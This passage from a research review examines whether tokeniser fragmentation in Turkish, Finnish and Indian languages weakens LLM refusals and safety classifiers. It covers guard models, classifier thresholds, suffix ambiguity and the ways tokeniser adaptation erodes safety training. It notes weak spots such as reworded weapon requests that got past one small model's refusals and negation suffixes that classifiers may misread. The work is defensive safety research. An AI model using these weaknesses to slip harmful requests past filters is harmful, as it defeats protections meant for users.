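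The separation score is also an unreliable guide to refusals. Llama failed to refuse only 3.5% of harmful requests in German but 82.9% in Yoruba, where its score was higher. Wang and colleagues explain that harmful requests in Yoruba form a compact group that still lies too close to the harmless ones, which gives a moderate score. The score matches refusals much better in Qwen 2.5 14B, the model in the table with Bashkir. Bashkir and Tajik both score close to zero in that model, so whatever blurs the distinction between harmful and harmless requests affects Tajik, which lacks long suffix chains, almost as much as Bashkir.

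### Unknown tokens in Indian languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) could not rule out the tokeniser as a cause, because it checked only for unknown tokens. The study gave ten models 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages, translated by native speakers. Only 12.8% of prompts received the same safety label in every language. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri ran 5,000 prompts through two tokenisers, found no unknown tokens, and concluded that gaps in script coverage did not cause the inconsistency.

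The two tokenisers belong to IndicBERT and XLM-R, which were not among the ten models. They split the prompts into 1.33 and 1.47 tokens per word, far fewer than many general-purpose tokenisers produce for such languages. A tokeniser that starts from bytes never produces unknown tokens, however finely it splits a word, so finding none would not be evidence against fragmentation even with the ten models' own tokenisers. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri acknowledge that tokenisers differ in how finely they split words.

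The refusal rates are a little more informative. Refusals were especially common in Odia, Punjabi, Gujarati and Telugu, and only Telugu is agglutinative. They were not especially common in the other three agglutinative languages in the study, Tamil, Kannada and Malayalam.

### Matched models with different tokenisers

The most convincing test would compare models that are identical except for the tokeniser. Altıntaş and colleagues built 14 such models to study abilities other than refusal. All have the same architecture, mix of training text and starting parameters, and any token that appears in two vocabularies has the same initial values in both models.

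An earlier Turkish experiment shows how to vary a tokeniser's training data without changing the model's. *Unpacking Tokenization* (2024) trained one Turkish tokeniser on a million documents and another on only ten, and used a third that split text into characters. It then pretrained a model with each tokeniser on the same large collection of Turkish web pages, and tested the models on inference, summarisation and question generation.

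A researcher could test this by training four models, combining two tokenisers with two amounts of Turkish safety data. The safety training would otherwise be the same, and each model would receive the same harmful and harmless requests. If fragmentation weakens refusals, then of two models trained on the same data, the one whose tokeniser splits words more should refuse harmful requests less reliably. A wider gap between the two models with little Turkish safety data would mean that fragmentation matters mainly when the training data contains few Turkish refusals.

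The researcher would have to choose whether to train the models on the same text or the same number of tokens. If the text is the same, the model whose tokeniser splits words more processes more tokens and uses more computing power. If the number of tokens is the same, that model trains on less Turkish text. Running the experiment both ways would show whether the choice affects the results. The models would also need a comprehension test, since a model can't refuse a request for the right reason unless it understands the request.

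The test needs only about 1,000 harmful requests per model to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the unsafe-answer rate from 10% to 14%. Training is the expensive part, particularly because each version should be trained several times to rule out luck. Small models would be affordable, but they might exaggerate the effect if larger models are better at reassembling fragmented words.

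### Comparing requests within one language

It takes fewer resources to compare requests in the same language and check whether a model fails more often on those with more fragmented words. This keeps the amount of training data in the language fixed. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of English requests and 20% of Turkish ones, regardless of how their words split. In a combined sample, requests with more tokens per word would get harmful answers more often because most of them would be Turkish, but there would be no such link within each language.

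Outside safety, Meister found that giving each language its own baseline in a regression noticeably changed how well fertility predicted models' handling of text.

Fragmentation could plausibly affect refusals within a single language. Li, Liu and Wu reported in July 2026 that splitting safety-relevant words can weaken refusals in English. Their finding does not show whether the splits caused by ordinary Turkish and Finnish suffixes have a similar effect.

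MSafeTemp already has suitable requests, because its HarmBench test has many versions of each of 200 harmful sentences. A researcher could fit

log-odds of a harmful answer = a + b × tokens per word + c × length + d × word frequency

with a separate value of a for each of the 200 sentences. Each version would then be compared only with other versions of the same sentence. A clearly positive b in Turkish or Finnish would support the fragmentation argument, and a value near zero would count against it.

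Vocabulary is the main difficulty in isolating the effect of fragmentation. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) links refusal to individual words in a prompt, so replacing one substance or target with another could change the response for reasons unrelated to tokenisation. Rare words also tend to split into more pieces, and a model may represent their meanings less accurately however they are split. The best comparisons would be between words of similar meaning and frequency that split differently.

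Measuring frequency requires access to the model's training text. Olmo would be a good candidate because its developer publishes that text, and because Olmo gave unsafe answers far more often in Turkish and Finnish than in English.

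## Safety classifiers for Turkish and Finnish text

The fourth premise also covers safety classifiers, which may make more mistakes in Turkish and Finnish than in English. BabelGuard, a guard model trained partly on Turkish, did as well in Turkish as in English, though on a narrow test. The most detailed Finnish results come from a toxicity classifier that wrongly flags almost half of harmless comments. Its tokeniser was built for Finnish, so its machine-translated training data is a more likely cause of these errors than fragmentation.

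### Encoders and guard models

Small classifiers are usually encoders, such as BERT and its Finnish counterpart, FinBERT. An encoder processes a whole text at once. To use one for moderation, developers add a layer that turns the encoder's summary of the text into a probability that the text is toxic, then train it on labelled examples. The base version of BERT has only 110 million parameters, so it is practical for a website to run a model of this size on every comment.

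A guard model is a language model that generates its label as text, and it is usually much larger than other safety classifiers. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model that takes a list of harm categories and a conversation as input, then generates "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", along with the category of any harm. A separate version of Qwen3Guard labels each token as the monitored model produces it.

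Recall is the share of harmful texts that a classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful.

Fragmentation could cause classifier errors by making texts too long to read in full. BERT-style encoders read at most 512 tokens, and a Turkish or Finnish text reaches that limit sooner than its English translation. The limit could affect long articles but would rarely affect forum comments, and guard models generally accept much longer inputs. A tokeniser can also split an important suffix or merge it with its neighbours, so that the classifier fails to recognise it.

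The threshold is another possible problem, because developers may choose it using English texts. Suppose a classifier flags every text that scores above 0.5. Two harmful English texts score 0.9 and 0.7, two harmful Turkish texts score 0.6 and 0.4, and harmless texts in both languages score 0.1. The classifier scores every harmful text above every harmless one, but it misses one of the two harmful Turkish texts. Lowering the threshold for Turkish to 0.3 would catch both without retraining the classifier or flagging any harmless texts.

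### Suffixes that change the label

Turkish *yapma* can mean "don't do it" or "the act of doing". The negative suffix and the suffix that turns a verb into a noun are both spelled *ma* here, so even a tokeniser that splits words exactly at morpheme boundaries produces *yap* and *ma* for both meanings. A classifier has to use the surrounding words and any later suffixes to distinguish them.

| Turkish | Meaning | What settles the meaning |
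|---|---|---|
| *Bomba yapma!* | "Don't make a bomb!" | The sentence ends there, as a command |
| *bomba yapma yöntemi* | "method of making a bomb" | A noun follows |
| *bomba yapmayı anlat* | "explain how to make a bomb" | The case ending *-yı*, which commands cannot take |
| *bomba yapmayın* | "don't make a bomb" (plural or polite) | The command ending *-yın* |

Without punctuation or context, *bomba yapma* could be a warning or the title of a manual. The forms *yapmayı* and *yapmayın* differ by one letter. If a tokeniser has an entry for *yapmayı*, it may split *yapmayın* into *yapmayı* and *n*, much as the small vocabulary in the worked example split *evlerden* into *evlerde* and *n*. The classifier would then receive a token that means "making", and only the *n* would show that the text is a warning.

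The negative suffix can be easy to miss in longer verbs. Altinok divides *gelmeyecekti* "was not going to come" into *gel*, *me*, *yecek* and *ti*, where *me* is the negative suffix. Without the negation, the word is *gelecekti* "was going to come".

In Finnish, *luvatta* means "without permission" and *luvalla* means "with permission". Both come from *lupa* "permission", and only the ending separates these two questions:

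- *Miten avaan puhelimen omistajan luvatta?* "How do I unlock a phone without the owner's permission?"
- *Miten avaan puhelimen omistajan luvalla?* "How do I unlock a phone with the owner's permission?"

Recognising the ending is necessary here but not always enough. *Voiko poliisi avata puhelimen omistajan luvatta?* means "Can the police unlock a phone without the owner's permission?", which is a harmless legal question. The classifier also has to detect that the user is asking about the law and not for instructions.

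*Luvatta* and *luvalla* are spelled differently, so they produce different tokens unless the tokeniser replaces them with an unknown token. Fragmentation can only make the difference harder to learn. The ending *-tta* is also uncommon in modern Finnish, which usually expresses "without" as a separate word, *ilman*, so a classifier may have seen few examples of it.

A simple way to test for this is to compare a classifier's harm scores for requests that use *omistajan luvatta* and *ilman omistajan lupaa*, which both mean "without the owner's permission" in Finnish. If the requests with *luvatta* consistently get lower scores, the classifier is probably misreading the ending. The Qwen team already trains Qwen3Guard on pairs of similar requests with opposite labels, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. Adding pairs that differ only in a suffix could address this weakness.

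Turkish word order could cause particular trouble for classifiers that label a text token by token. In *Bu iki maddeyi karıştırmayın* "Don't mix these two substances", the negation comes after the substances and the verb stem, so a classifier could flag this safety warning before reaching the negation. English and Finnish put the negation first, with "don't" and *älkää*. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* says that its token-by-token version may make more errors in low-resource languages, partly because it sees only the start of a text. The problem with Turkish negation is predicted from grammar rather than measured.

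### Guard models tested on Turkish

In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one of the few guard-model tests that include Turkish. They used language models to extract safety rules from 17 laws and policy documents on AI, then to write requests that break or respect each rule. The requests cover 13 language settings, but not Finnish. The researchers trained their own guard model, BabelGuard, on part of this material and compared it with 11 others.

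The table gives results for plain requests, averaged over all 13 settings. A dash means the study does not list a model's training languages.

| Guard model | Languages in its safety training data | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard 7B | Turkish but not Finnish | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 17 languages, neither Turkish nor Finnish | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
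| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94% from 13 languages, neither Turkish nor Finnish | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | – | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | – | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

These averages are weak evidence about the effect of language, because many of the rules concern how companies may develop and use AI, which ordinary moderation models were not designed to judge. OpenAI's model caught almost nothing here but had an F1 of 0.76 on RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic prompts. BabelGuard had the advantage of being trained on the same rules and receiving the relevant rule with each request.

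A second set of requests disguises the harmful aim as a professional or bureaucratic enquiry. PolyGuard's recall fell to 21% on these requests and Qwen3Guard's to 4%. BabelGuard still caught 97% of them, but it also flagged 19% of the harmless requests.

BabelGuard's F1 is available by language.

| Text to classify | Turkish | Korean | English | Range over 13 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95–0.99 |
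| Disguised requests | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Answers | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.62–0.68 |

The Turkish and English scores are nearly the same. BabelGuard is based on a version of Qwen 2.5, and Qwen's tokenisers split Turkish words into about twice as many tokens as English ones. So a guard model with Turkish training data can apparently classify Turkish requests well despite heavy fragmentation.

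The Turkish test, however, covers only ten rules, compared with 157 for Chinese and 90 for French. When Zhao, Chen and colleagues left some rules out of BabelGuard's training and then tested it on them, its average F1 on plain requests was 0.83 with the rule supplied and 0.72 without it.

Language models also chose the labels treated as correct. Turkish annotators agreed with 85.5% of these labels on plain requests, so an F1 of 0.97 partly reflects how well BabelGuard learned to label as those models do. For answers, its average recall was only 0.49, so it missed about half of the harmful ones in a set designed to be borderline.

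### Guard models in languages they were not trained on

PolyGuard is better evidence of how a classifier performs in languages it was not trained on. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained it on 1.91 million examples, most of them machine translations of WildGuardMix. Its 17 languages include Korean, Polish and Czech, but not Turkish or Finnish.

The gaps in this list affect some of the refusal results described earlier. Krasnodębska and colleagues used PolyGuard as a judge for RefusEU, but PolyGuard had no safety training in Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian or Latvian. Mistakes by the judge could therefore account for some of the high rates of unsafe answers in Slovenian and Latvian. They also used a second judge, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

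The Qwen team compared several guard models on RTP-LX. Qwen3Guard appears twice in the table because a developer can count its "controversial" label as unsafe (strict) or safe (loose). The last column would include any Turkish or Finnish results.

| Guard model | F1 in English | F1 in Korean | Average F1 in 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
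| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

WildGuard, whose training data was in English, does far worse in Korean than in English. PolyGuard, trained largely on translations of that data, does almost as well in Korean as in English. The comparison isn't exact because the two have different base models, but it suggests that safety data makes a large difference in an agglutinative language. PolyGuard's training covers at most eight of the 30 languages in the last column, so its average of 0.79 must come largely from cross-lingual transfer. Qwen3Guard, which its developers say supports 119 languages, does better still, although only 5.6% of its training data is outside its 13 main languages.

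A model that scores well on RTP-LX may still misjudge subtler texts. De Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2025) found in *RTP-LX* that language models had particular difficulty with harm that depends on context, such as microaggressions. The models also agreed poorly with human judges on how toxic a prompt was overall.

### Thresholds in different languages

Switching Qwen3Guard from its strict threshold to its loose one lowers F1 by 17 points in English, 31 in Korean and an average of 40 in the 30 other languages. The loose threshold flags fewer prompts, so the loss must come from lower recall. If precision were perfect, the F1 scores at the loose threshold would mean that the model catches 60% of toxic prompts in English, 38% in Korean and 28% in the other languages. A developer who tested only in English could easily underestimate how many toxic prompts the model misses in other languages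 at that threshold.

Fragmentation does not explain the pattern well. F1 fell by 28 points in Chinese, which has no long suffix chains, and by only 12 in Spanish. The amount of safety data does not explain it either, because Korean makes up 9.9% of Qwen3Guard's training data and Spanish 2.7%. The prompts may differ, with blunter insults in some languages than in others.

The better setting also depends on the test. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that the loose version of Qwen3Guard 8B scored higher than the strict one in both English (89.4 and 81.1) and Korean (90.6 and 86.3). Six of the nine guard models in that comparison scored higher in Korean than in English, including WildGuard (88.2 in Korean and 82.2 in English), which did very poorly in Korean on RTP-LX. A gap between languages on one test is therefore weak evidence of a general weakness. To choose a threshold for Turkish, a developer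 would need labelled Turkish texts similar to those the classifier will be used on.

### Turkish encoders with different tokenisers

Two of the earlier Turkish tokeniser comparisons that Altinok summarises included tasks close to moderation. In one, Toraman and colleagues tested five tokenisers on six tasks, including hate-speech detection. The tokenisers split text into characters, BPE tokens, WordPiece tokens, morphemes or whole words.

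The slight lead of BPE and WordPiece over morphemes, mentioned earlier, is for all six tasks combined, so it may not hold for hate speech alone. Still, it gives no reason to expect that splitting words at morpheme boundaries would much improve a Turkish hate-speech classifier. The whole-word tokeniser did poorly because it replaced words outside its vocabulary with an unknown token, which erased their suffixes. Splitting text into characters also gave poor results.

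In Kaya and Tantuğ's experiments, larger vocabularies helped with name recognition and question answering, where the model has to find particular words, but not with sentiment analysis, where it gives one label to the whole text.

Moderation resembles sentiment analysis in that a few clear words often reveal that a comment is hostile, so the classifier can miss several suffixes and still label it correctly. Because few texts depend on a single suffix, a classifier that consistently misread words like *yapmayın* could still have a good average score. Only a test made up of texts that do depend on one suffix would show the problem.

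Altinok's paper reports that BERTurk, a standard Turkish encoder, identified grammatical case correctly only 12% of the time. This low score is more likely due to a fault in the test than to encoders being very bad at reading endings. A program that labelled every noun as nominative, the most common case, would probably score higher, and BERTurk labelled 93% of parts of speech correctly.

### Toxic comments in Finnish

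Research on Finnish moderation has relied heavily on machine translation. For *Toxicity Detection in Finnish Using Machine Translation*, Eskelinen, Silvala and colleagues (2023) translated Jigsaw, a large English dataset of Wikipedia editors' comments labelled for toxicity. Training on the translation gave better results than training a multilingual encoder on the English original and applying it to Finnish. Their best model was a version of FinBERT, so its Finnish vocabulary may have helped as well. Kielipankki, the Language Bank of Finland, lists the translated data, the trained classifier and a set of annotated Finnish forum comments.

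In *Machine Translation and Toxicity Detection in Finnish*, Eskelinen (2025) added nine smaller translated data sets and trained a new classifier based on FinBERT. The test used 600 real comments from Suomi24, a Finnish discussion forum.

| Comments | Flagged as toxic | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 301 toxic | 260 | 41 |
| 299 harmless | 131 | 168 |

Recall is 86%, but the false-positive rate is 44%. The average of the F1 scores for toxic and harmless comments is 0.71, compared with 0.61 for the 2023 classifier on the same test.

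An error rate this high would be a serious problem on a real forum, where most comments are harmless. If 50 of every 1,000 comments were toxic, the classifier would catch about 43 of them and wrongly flag about 416 others, so fewer than one in ten flagged comments would be toxic. Eskelinen recommends using the classifier to help human moderators, not replace them.

Fragmentation is unlikely to be the main cause. FinBERT has a Finnish-only vocabulary, so it splits Finnish words much less than a multilingual model does. The 2023 classifier, also based on FinBERT, scored 0.81 on translated Wikipedia comments and 0.61 on the Suomi24 comments. Both tests used the same tokeniser, but the kind of text, the share of toxic comments and the annotators' definition of toxicity all differed.

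Translation errors may not be the main problem either. When Kumar and colleagues had people label English texts and their translations in 16 other languages, the majority labels matched almost perfectly. The languages did not include Finnish, but the result suggests that translations usually keep the original label. Translated Wikipedia comments and tweets may not contain the insults, slang and topics that appear on a Finnish forum. More translated data of the same kind seems to help little, since leaving out any one of the ten data sets, including Jigsaw, gave scores between 0.67 and 0.71.

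Raising the threshold for flagging a comment, for example to a 0.7 probability of being toxic, would do little to reduce the false alarms, although Eskelinen suggests it could help. Only 12 of the 600 comments received a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, because the classifier nearly always gives a very high or very low probability, even when it is wrong. If all 12 were false alarms and the higher threshold removed them all, the false-positive rate would still be 40%.

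Changing the balance of training examples looks more promising. About half of Eskelinen's training texts were toxic, which may have made the classifier flag too many comments. The Qwen team found that doubling the share of safe examples made Qwen3Guard less likely to flag borderline texts. Adding harmless comments from Finnish forums could have the same effect, and would also give the classifier more examples of the language it has to classify.

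## Replacing or extending the tokeniser of a trained model

Developers can represent Turkish or Finnish text in fewer tokens by changing a model's tokeniser, but this may not make the model's refusals more reliable. No published study appears to measure refusals before and after such a change in either language. The change also requires further training, which can weaken the effects of earlier safety training.

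### Adding vocabulary entries

A model has a vector, a long list of numbers, for every entry in its vocabulary. A developer who adds *evler* "houses" to the tokeniser must therefore also give the model a vector for it. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, follow the usual procedure:

1. Train a separate tokeniser on text in the new language.
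2. Add its 10,000 most frequent tokens that the model's vocabulary lacks.
3. Start each new token with the average of the vectors of the old tokens that used to spell it.
4. Continue pretraining on text in the language, so that the model learns to use the new tokens.

If the old tokeniser split *evler* into *ev* and *ler*, averaging their vectors starts the new *evler* token halfway between them. Averaging ignores order, which matters in a suffixing language. *Evdekiler* means "those in the house" and *evlerdeki* means "the one in the houses". New tokens for *dekiler* and *lerdeki* would both start as the average of *de*, *ki* and *ler*, and only further training could separate them.

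The company Gnani.AI used a similar method for a model it released in October 2026. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, started from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano and continued its tokeniser's BPE merges on text in eight Indian languages, which added 32,000 entries to the existing 131,072. The first four languages below are agglutinative.

| Language | Fertility before | Fertility after | Reduction |
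|---|---|---|---|
| Malayalam | 4.97 | 2.77 | 44% |
| Telugu | 3.96 | 2.37 | 40% |
| Kannada | 3.86 | 2.34 | 40% |
| Tamil | 3.77 | 2.29 | 39% |
| Hindi | 2.05 | 1.66 | 19% |
| Mean of all eight | 3.55 | 2.18 | 39% |

Turkish would probably gain less. GPT-4o's tokeniser already has a Turkish fertility of 2.33, and tokenisers built only for Turkish reach about 1.5 to 1.8, so fertility would more realistically fall by a quarter to a third.

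The gain also depends on how people type. The new tokeniser uses 2.31 tokens per word for Tamil in its own script but 5.96 for Tamil in Latin letters. A Turkish extension could have a milder version of this problem when people type without Turkish letters, for example *isik* for *ışık* "light".

New tokens can also damage a model's English, because they compete with the old ones for probability each time the model chooses a token. Raj and colleagues tracked this with HellaSwag, an English test in which the model picks the most sensible ending for a text and random guessing scores 25%.

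| Stage | HellaSwag |
|---|---|
| Original model | 79.0% |
| New tokens added, with averaged vectors | 71.5% |
| New vectors trained, old ones drifting by mistake | 34.0% |
| New vectors trained on Indian-language text only | 50.0% |
| New vectors trained with 10% English text | 79.0% |

The researchers had meant to keep the old vectors fixed, but weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks parameters slightly at each step, changed them by about 4% over 8,000 steps. English refusals could degrade in the same way, since an opening such as "I'm sorry" would also have to compete with the new tokens. A recovered HellaSwag score would not show that refusals had recovered too.

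### Replacing the whole vocabulary

A developer can instead replace the old vocabulary with one built for the new language. This can keep the model smaller than extending the vocabulary would. Extension added 32,000 entries to Gnani.AI's model, and 172 million parameters, because each entry has two vectors of 2,688 numbers. But replacing the vocabulary removes many of the tokens through which the model learned English, including those in its English refusals. Raj and colleagues decided against replacement because it would break what the original model had learned about its tokens.

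Developers can copy the vectors of tokens that appear in both vocabularies and estimate the rest by averaging or with a second neural network trained to predict them. Changing the vocabulary seems to improve a model's abilities only slightly. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite one study that described the overall effect of adding vocabulary as minor and another that found no clear trend with or without a new tokeniser.

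Changing how a tokeniser splits text without retraining the model can harm the model. *ufakzeka-1*, a small Turkish model, was trained without the rule for English contractions, which splits *Ankara'da* "in Ankara" in the wrong place. Restoring the rule after training raised the model's perplexity from 15.4 to 19.0 on a short text with many apostrophes, and changed two of its six answers to test prompts.

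### Building on morphemes or syllables

A tokeniser can also use grammar instead of frequency. Raja's VerChol first looks for the whole word in its vocabulary. If that fails, it tries to split the word into a root and suffixes, then into syllables, and finally into characters. On 483,313 different Tamil words, it averaged 1.86 tokens per word, compared with 2.85 for a BPE tokeniser trained on the same text. The BPE vocabulary was half the size of VerChol's, but a version of VerChol with 12,991 entries still averaged 1.89. These figures count every word once, however common it is, so they overstate the effect of rare words on ordinary text. Raja has only outlined versions for Turkish and Finnish.

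Turkish syllables follow six patterns of consonants and vowels, so a program can find them without a dictionary. *HeceTokenizer* (Gulgonul, 2026) builds a vocabulary of about 8,000 syllables. It splits *evlerimizden* ("from our houses") into *ev*, *le*, *ri*, *miz* and *den*, which keeps the stem and the last suffix whole but cuts through the other two suffixes. It also splits some stems. *Gün* ("day") is a single token when it stands alone, but *günümüze* ("to our day") becomes *gü*, *nü*, *mü* and *ze*.

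Gulgonul tested how well a tiny model using this tokeniser could find the passage that answers a Turkish question, and compared its results with published ones for models 200 times larger. The morpheme tokeniser in the table, by Bayram and colleagues, gives suffix variants such as -ler and -lar a single entry, so vowel harmony no longer splits their counts between separate entries.

| Tokeniser | Tokens per word | Correct passage in the top five |
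|---|---|---|
| Syllables, searching extracts of eight syllables | 3.22 | 50.3% |
| Syllables, searching whole passages | 3.22 | 37.9% |
| Morphemes, with BPE for unknown words | 2.91 | 46.9% |
| Best of the BPE tokenisers | 1.82 | 35.4% |

Gulgonul credits the syllables for the top score, but much of that score comes from searching short extracts, which the other models did not do. With whole passages, the syllable tokeniser did worse than the morpheme tokeniser and only slightly better than BPE. Still, the two tokenisers that split words most did best, so a lower token count is a poor goal in itself. A developer who wanted to use either tokeniser in an existing model would have to replace the model's vocabulary.

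### How adaptation could weaken refusals

A new tokeniser could weaken refusals even if the model's other parameters stayed the same. Suppose the old tokeniser split *bombayı* ("the bomb" as a direct object) into *bom*, *bay* and *ı*, and the model learned to refuse requests containing that sequence. If the new tokeniser has a single entry for *bombayı*, the model receives a token that never appeared in its safety training. Setting the new token's vector to the average of the three old ones may preserve some of the association with danger, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

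Further training is the better-documented risk. Even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety training, according to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), because the parameter changes themselves can do damage.

Further training does not always undo safety training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives safety scores for Llama 3.1 8B, where higher is safer. In one set of results, safety training raised the score from 1.44 to 2.48, and the score was 2.56 after helpfulness training followed. In another, safety training raised the score from 0.95 to 2.44, and helpfulness training then lowered it only to 2.22. Learning a language from hundreds of millions of tokens of web text changes a model much more than helpfulness training does, so it could do more damage.

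Later training can also remove a habit by not rewarding it. Raj and colleagues finished training their model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, structured output, office tasks and multiple-choice questions, none of which rewarded answering in the user's language. On a reading test in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. The model could apparently still read the languages, because its accuracy on answers in the right script roughly doubled. Refusals could fade in the same way if later training rewards only completed tasks.

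The finished model scored 86.5% on the IndicSafe prompts, with 85.6% for harmful instructions and 70.3% for gender and caste discrimination. Raj and colleagues give no score for the starting model, so we can't tell from these figures whether the new tokeniser and training made the model safer or less safe.

### Chat models with new tokens

Yamaguchi and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of new tokens from that of further pretraining. They adapted chat models already trained to follow instructions to seven languages, including Tamil and Telugu. They excluded languages in the Latin alphabet because these tend to fragment less. One version of each model received only further pretraining, and another also received 10,000 new tokens. The table gives average scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows English instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

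| Model | Original | Further pretraining only | Further pretraining and new tokens | ElChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70% | 37% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 30% | 34% | 47% |
| Qwen 3 14B (three languages) | 65% | 61% | 55% | 60% |

Further pretraining caused the damage in the two smaller models, and adding new tokens slightly reduced it. New tokens increased the damage only in Qwen 3.

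Yamaguchi and colleagues' method, ElChat, tries to repair the damage without more training. It blends the adapted model's layers with the original's and restores the original vectors of the special tokens that mark conversation turns. Restoring those few vectors accounted for 8 of Llama's 47 points. These vectors might also matter for refusals, because safety training uses the conversation format too.

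The researchers report that adapted models usually became safer, but their tests did not measure refusals. Two of the tests, ToxiGen and ImplicitHate, measure how strongly a model favours benign sentences over hateful ones. Qwen 2.5's average on ToxiGen rose from 9% to 14% with further pretraining, and to 20% with both further pretraining and new tokens. Because the score depends on sentence probabilities, changing the tokeniser may shift it without changing how the model answers requests. The third test, TruthfulQA, covers common misconceptions. After further pretraining alone, Llama scored 0% on it in Tamil and 94% in Sinhala, which looks more like a fault in the test than a difference in safety.

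### Finnish without a new tokeniser

The developers of Poro 2, a family of Finnish models, kept Llama 3.1's tokeniser. Zosa, Luoma and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Pretraining*, judged it less efficient for Finnish than a custom one but good enough. They continued pretraining on 165 billion tokens, of which 30% were Finnish, 30% English, 30% code and 10% mathematics.

| Test scores | Llama 3.1 8B | Poro 2 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Poro 2 70B |
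|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish average | 39.2 | 50.0 | 60.3 | 64.2 |
| English average without mathematics | 64.3 | 63.2 | 71.4 | 71.9 |
| English mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.0 | 54.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |

Both models improved in Finnish even though the tokeniser still split the text in the same way, so the tokeniser was not their main limitation. The smaller model lost much of its English mathematics ability even though the training mix included mathematics, while the larger model lost none. If adaptation affects refusals in the same way, it should be riskier for small models.

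Poro 2 can't show whether they do, because Zosa and colleagues started from Llama's base models, which hadn't been through Meta's safety training. A base model needs its own safety data. K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, gave safe answers to only 20.5% of HarmBench requests before safety fine-tuning, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025).

Poro 2 may have learned some refusals indirectly, since Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model with safety training, wrote the answers to about 650,000 Finnish prompts in Poro 2's training data. Poro 2's preference data was only in English, because adding Finnish translations did not improve results on general tests. Neither Zosa and colleagues nor AMD Silo AI's *Poro 2 70B Instruct Model Card* lists a test of refusals. They list tests of instruction following and conversation, but a model could score well on these while answering harmful requests.

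### A Turkish model trained from scratch

Training from scratch lets a developer choose both the tokeniser and the safety data. *ufakzeka-1* shows that a good tokeniser alone is not enough. The model has 151 million parameters, cost about $286 to build, and uses a Turkish tokeniser that splits words much less than multilingual tokenisers do.

One of its tests has 64 requests about chemical, biological and incendiary weapons. An early version refused all 64, but its developer had used the same request template for the test and the training data. When he reworded the requests, the same model refused only 34, because it had learned to refuse a phrasing rather than a type of request. It refused a question about how sarin is made but answered one asking it to explain the synthesis step by step. Both begin with the bare word *sarin*, which the tokeniser splits the same way each time, so fragmentation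 of that word can't explain the difference.

The developer then wrote ten request templates for each weapon, with 24 to 68 phrasings each, and added harmless questions about the same substances. With the tokeniser unchanged, the released model refused all 64 requests whose wording was not in its training data. It also answered all 18 harmless questions that sounded dangerous.

The test is small and narrow. Even with no failures in 64 requests, the true failure rate on similar requests could be nearly 5%. The developer also warns that the model's safety training won't withstand determined attacks. He didn't try a second tokeniser, and a worse one might have made the refusals harder to learn. But a model with little fragmentation still failed to refuse nearly half the requests, and better data fixed this.

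### New tokens or more safety examples

For a developer whose model refuses poorly in Turkish or Finnish, safety examples are a better first step than a new tokeniser. RefusEU needed only a few thousand examples per language, and MSafeTemp made models safer in dozens of languages without changing their tokenisers. A new tokeniser requires much more training. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens per language, and Raj and colleagues used about 3 billion tokens for the new vectors alone, then 1.27 trillion for further pretraining.

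Speed and cost are better reasons to change the tokeniser. Yamaguchi and colleagues' adapted models generated text two to six times as fast, though most of the languages they tested fragment more than Turkish. A developer who wants this gain should do the safety training after adding the new tokens and completing further pretraining, so that the refusal examples use the final tokens and no later training weakens the refusals. The safety training should include English examples too, since the adaptation may also have weakened English refusals.
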